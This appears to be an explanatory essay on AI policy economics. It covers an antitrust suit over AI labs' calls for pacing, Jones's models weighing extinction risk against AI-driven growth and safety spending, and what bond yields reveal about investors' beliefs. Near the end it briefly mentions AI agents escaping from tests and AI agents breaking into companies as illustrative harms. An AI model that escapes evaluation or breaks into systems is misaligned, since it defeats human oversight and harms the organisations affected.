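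The plaintiffs' main evidence is that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all publicly supported Amodei's proposal on the day he published it. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs trace the alleged coordination to the July petition in which AI staff asked for government help with pacing. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself or, according to AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to the companies asking the government for regulation.

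The plaintiffs may find it hard to prove their case. US law prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict competition, but publicly supporting an idea isn't necessarily agreeing to carry it out. They would also have to show harm, and the companies had not collectively slowed anything when the plaintiffs sued. Courts also generally protect companies that jointly ask the government for new laws, and much of what Amodei and the July petitioners did was ask for such laws.

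An actual agreement to limit training would be legally riskier, even if the companies sincerely wanted to prevent a catastrophe. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from an engineers' association, which had argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. Amodei recognised the problem in his essay and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety discussions. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to start working on AI safety.

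OpenAI can improve its own tests and admit outside evaluators without consulting a rival. It would take a much greater legal risk if it agreed with Anthropic on how fast each could improve its models. Companies wouldn't need such an agreement if Congress set the same limits for every developer, which would also stop a careful company from losing customers to a reckless one.

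## How do economists weigh a small chance of extinction against nearer losses?

Economists compare a small chance of extinction with nearer losses by putting a dollar value on both. On standard US figures, even a small chance of extinction is a larger expected loss than a severe financial crisis. But a government can't divide its budget on this basis alone, because it also needs to know how much risk each extra dollar would remove, and nobody has measured that for extinction.

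### The value of a statistical life

Economists start with what people will pay for small cuts in their own risk of death. Suppose polluted water will kill one resident of a town of 100,000 at random this year. If each resident would pay $100 to clean the water, the town would pay $10 million to prevent one death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life, and they estimate it from choices such as how much extra pay workers want for dangerous jobs. It applies to small risks spread across many people, so the town might spend far more to rescue a particular child trapped in a well.

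Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) that US agencies routinely value a life at $10 million or more when they assess safety policies. At $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the US produces per person in a year.

The method works best for tiny risks. Few people could pay $10 million to avoid certain death, and many would struggle to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk. Multiplying $10 million by a large risk therefore exaggerates what people could pay.

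### Extinction and a financial crisis compared

The following figures are an illustration, not a forecast. Assume a 20% chance of a financial crisis that costs 10% of a year's output, in a country that produces $90,000 per person:

expected loss from the crisis = 0.20 × 0.10 × $90,000 = $1,800 per person

expected loss from extinction = probability of extinction × $10 million per person

The two expected losses are equal when the probability of extinction is 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600. If the probability is 1%, the expected loss from extinction is more than 50 times that from the crisis. A longer or more certain crisis narrows the gap.

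| Financial crisis | Expected loss per person | Extinction risk with the same expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of losing 10% of output for one year | $1,800 | 0.018% |
| 20% chance of losing 10% of output for five years | $9,000 | 0.09% |
| Certain loss of 10% of output for five years | $45,000 | 0.45% |

How much to spend on each danger also depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk. Suppose a government has $300 per person to spend, or roughly $100 billion in the United States. Spending it on better bank supervision would cut the chance of the one-year crisis from 20% to 15%, which is worth $450 per person. If the same money spent on AI safety cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.999%, it would be worth only $100 per person, and bank supervision would be the better choice. If it cut the risk to 0.99%, less than a hundredth of a percentage point lower, it would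 be worth $1,000 per person, and AI safety would be the better choice.

The same arithmetic applies to slowing AI development. If a slowdown cost 1% of output every year for ten years, each person would lose about $9,000. The slowdown would be worth it if it reduced the risk of extinction by at least 0.09 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.91%.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

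Jones's first paper on the subject, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which became a journal article in 2024, asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for the wealth AI might bring. In the simpler of its two models, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but also brings a constant yearly risk of extinction. People should keep using the AI until:

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly extinction risk

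Jones estimates that a year of life for an average American today is worth about 6 times yearly consumption, or about $250,000 compared with $40,000. This ratio rises as people get richer, since they have more to lose by dying and less need for more money. If the extinction risk is 1% a year, people should start using the AI and stop when the ratio reaches 10. If the risk is 2%, the cutoff falls to 5, and they shouldn't use it at all because the ratio is already above the cutoff.

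How long people should keep running the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. With a 1% yearly risk of extinction, people should then run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, consumption can raise wellbeing only up to a limit, so people should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction.

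In the second model, people face the risk only once, when they adopt the AI. They should adopt it if the risk is below a cutoff:

highest acceptable risk = 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare if the AI goes well)

The table shows Jones's cutoffs. The cutoffs in the last column apply if AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100.

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings unlimited consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
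|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

For γ of 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth doesn't justify much risk of extinction. Longer life justifies far more, because avoiding ordinary deaths and avoiding extinction both keep people alive. The prospect of longer life is therefore the strongest economic argument against slowing AI. If AI would cut everyone's yearly risk of death by half a percentage point, a year's delay would expose each person to that much extra risk. The delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about half a percentage point to make up for it. But Jones assumes the medical benefit rather than estimating it, and existing AI might deliver part of it.

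People may also disagree about AI because they have different incomes. Jones points out that an extra dollar matters more to a poor person, so people in poor countries might reasonably accept a gamble that rich people would refuse.

### Replies to Jones

Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds two possibilities that Jones left out. People could pause the deployment of advanced AI while they worked on safety, and the economy could grow in other ways in the meantime. Both weaken the case for accepting high risks, because people no longer have to choose between adopting dangerous AI immediately and giving up its benefits for good. Jones also acknowledged that it might be best to wait until safety work had reduced the risk.

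In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a stricter answer. They assume that AI would raise growth to 30% a year and set γ at 1.5, yet they would accept a one-off extinction risk only if it were below 0.28%. If AI were certain to cause extinction eventually, they would develop it only if extinction were at least 196 years away. Putting their growth rate and γ into Jones's second model gives a cutoff of about 14%, or 50 times as high, so the gap must come from the other assumptions. A policymaker who relied on just one of these models could be badly misled.

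### How much should people spend on safety?

Jones's 2025 paper assumes that people will develop AI anyway and asks how much they should spend to make it safer. He starts with COVID-19, when the United States faced a mortality risk of roughly 0.3% and gave up about 4% of its output through reduced economic activity. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous, so similar spending might be reasonable. Jones concedes that the comparison has many limitations and that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount.

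His model describes a person who divides income between consumption and safety. The best division satisfies:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × extinction risk × value of remaining life

Here s is the share of income spent on safety, and effectiveness is the percentage fall in risk when that spending rises by 1%. Jones first uses deliberately low numbers, with an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a remaining life worth 180 years of consumption. Multiplying them gives 1.8%, so people should spend nearly 2% of output on safety.

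The full model gives much higher results. In the main case, the risk is 1% over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's output would remove half of what can be removed. Jones finds that people should spend 15.8% of output every year for a decade, which would reduce the risk only from 1% to 0.67%. The next table shows how the results change when he varies one assumption at a time.

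| Assumption | Best yearly spending, as a share of output |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% |
| Extinction risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's output removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A statistical life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years instead of 10 | 10.2% |
| People also care about one future generation | 29.5% |

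Jones then ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including extinction risks between 0% and 2%. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs, but in 33% it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

The runs with no spending show why comparing expected losses can mislead. Under Jones's main assumptions about effectiveness, people should spend nothing if the extinction risk is below roughly 0.3%. But in the illustration above, extinction is a greater expected loss than the one-year crisis at any risk above 0.018%. Between 0.018% and roughly 0.3%, then, extinction is the larger danger, but general spending to reduce it isn't worth the cost. An unusually cheap measure, such as making developers report agents that escape from tests, could still be worthwhile.

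Jones doesn't present his percentages as spending targets. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports him saying that he can't give the exact right number. The claim that current spending is too low is easier to defend. Growiec and Prettner describe spending on AI safety as close to zero per cent of world output, so it could increase many times over and still be below 1%.

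### What would interest rates show?

Economists can also judge the danger by what investors expect. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed a test based on real interest rates, which are interest rates minus inflation. If people expected extinction soon, they would have little reason to save. They would also save less if they expected AI to make them enormously rich, because they wouldn't need the money later. In both cases, borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract savings. Real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low when they proposed the test, so they concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly wrong.

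Their paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), uses a standard formula called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g ÷ σ

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to shift spending between years. The term ρ measures how much people prefer having things now, and it rises with the risk of extinction. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, then growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%. Growth of 30% a year gives a real rate of 31%, far above anything in modern experience.

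Some evidence supports both parts of the theory. Using inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, Chow and colleagues found that when forecasters expected growth to be one percentage point higher, real interest rates were about 0.6 points higher. But growth forecasts explained at most about a quarter of the variation in rates, and much less in most tests. On the risk of death, they cite a study from Malawi in which people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. In another study, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

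High interest rates don't show whether people expect AI to bring prosperity or extinction, since both expectations raise rates. In *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi show that "doom" and "bliss" have identical effects on asset prices in their model, because money stops mattering in either case. Great uncertainty can instead lower rates, since worried people save more.

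Other critics question the link between growth and interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues accept that rates might not rise if AI created new products that kept people wanting more money to spend on them. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, finds that rates could rise substantially for a different reason, if people expected their share of AI's labour to depend on how wealthy they were when transformative AI arrived.

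The test is also not sensitive enough to detect the risks in Jones's model. By the Ramsey rule, a 1% chance of extinction over 30 years would raise a 30-year real interest rate by only about 0.03 percentage points. Investors could believe in a risk large enough to justify enormous safety spending without noticeably affecting bond yields.

### Do the high bond yields of 2026 mean anything?

Long-term interest rates rose sharply in 2026. On 24 September the yield on 30-year US government bonds passed 5.44%, the highest since 2004, before slipping to 5.404% the same day (Financial Express, *US 30-year Treasury yield hits 5.44%, highest since 2004*, 2026). That small daily movement was larger than the effect of a 1% extinction risk on the yield. In August, investors in 30-year inflation-linked bonds got a real yield of 2.973%, the highest since the government resumed selling them in 2010 (Tipswatch,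 *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*, 2026).

At first sight, this looks like what the test predicts. Investors' 30-year inflation expectations have stayed near 2.3% for five years, so the rise has been entirely in real yields (Morningstar, 2026). *The great rate reset* (Axios, 2026) describes a similar pattern in ten-year bonds.

But a real rate of about 3% is far below what explosive growth would produce. With the values Chow and colleagues used, it corresponds to ordinary growth of 2% a year. Fear of extinction would also have to be very strong to explain much of the rise. Investors would have to see roughly a 26% chance of extinction within 30 years for that fear alone to add one percentage point to a 30-year yield.

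There are more ordinary explanations for higher real yields. Governments and AI companies are borrowing heavily. The war in Iran raised energy prices, which led investors to expect higher rates from the Federal Reserve. Those expectations can raise real yields even if investors think inflation will eventually return to normal. Financial Express also mentions strong growth.

Studies of earlier years don't support an AI explanation either. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, examined why the natural rate of interest, the real short-term rate that investors expect once temporary shocks have passed, has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. They added up its movements in the three days around each important piece of news. It fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points around major AI releases. News about government budgets explained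 about a fifth of the rise, and Federal Reserve news explained none. They call the rise a puzzle. Their data end in 2025, so AI could have affected the 2026 surge differently.

Andrews and Farboodi had already found that bond yields fell around AI releases. The latest version of their paper, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on some bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that made forecasters expect general AI sooner. In a simple model, the average release either cut the yearly probability that investors gave to an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points or lowered the growth they expected. The first explanation is hard to believe, because over 30 releases that yearly probability would have fallen by nearly 3 percentage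 points.

Andrews and Farboodi admit that the model is restrictive and list other explanations, such as the possibility that AI's gains will go to rich people who save most of their income. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that faster growth would make it easier for the US government to pay its debts, so good news about AI makes Treasury bonds safer. Björkegren, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), finds that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight ones. Bond prices seem to react to AI news, but they don't show what investors think about extinction.

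### Can governments use these numbers?

The most basic objection is that nobody has measured the probability of extinction. Jones calls the yearly risks in his first paper "completely made up" and chose them to show how the model works. His second paper cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. He used much lower values, which makes his results more cautious, but those values are still guesses. The 20% chance of a financial crisis in the illustration is also invented, though economists can check such figures against past crises.

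A second objection is Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of a vast loss dominates the calculation. The illustration counts only people alive today. If it also counted a trillion future people, about 125 times the present population, and valued their lives equally, the extinction risk that matches the one-year financial crisis would fall from 0.018% to about 1 in 700,000. Almost any imaginable threat to humanity would then outrank a banking crisis, and small errors in the probability would determine the result.

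Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, respond by leaving future generations out of government policy on catastrophes. They think the argument from future generations would require people today to accept extreme sacrifices, which democratic governments can't ask of them. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending to prevent catastrophes. Jones's main results also ignore future generations, which limits the loss to about $10 million per living person, but the answer still depends on an unmeasured probability.

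Counting future people doesn't always favour caution. When Jones gave the future more weight, with γ at 3 and AI bringing unlimited consumption, the acceptable risk fell from 2.6% to 0.9%. But if AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk rose from 27% to 91%, because so many future people would live longer. Many readers will take that as a reason to distrust the model rather than accept a 91% chance of extinction. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, and adopting their view would lower the acceptable risk.

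A more practical difficulty for regulators is that they could not tell whether a rule on frontier models had prevented extinction, because the world would look the same if there had never been any danger. An agency that requires safer cars, by contrast, can count road deaths before and after the rule.

An agency can partly avoid this problem by justifying a rule with harms it can observe. If AI agents caused $20 billion of damage a year by breaking into companies, a rule that cost $5 billion and prevented half of that damage would be worthwhile even without an estimate of extinction risk. This approach works for safeguards that also protect banks, such as shutdown controls. It is much less useful for a long pause in AI development, because the costs would be large and visible, while the main benefit might be preventing a catastrophe, which no one could observe.
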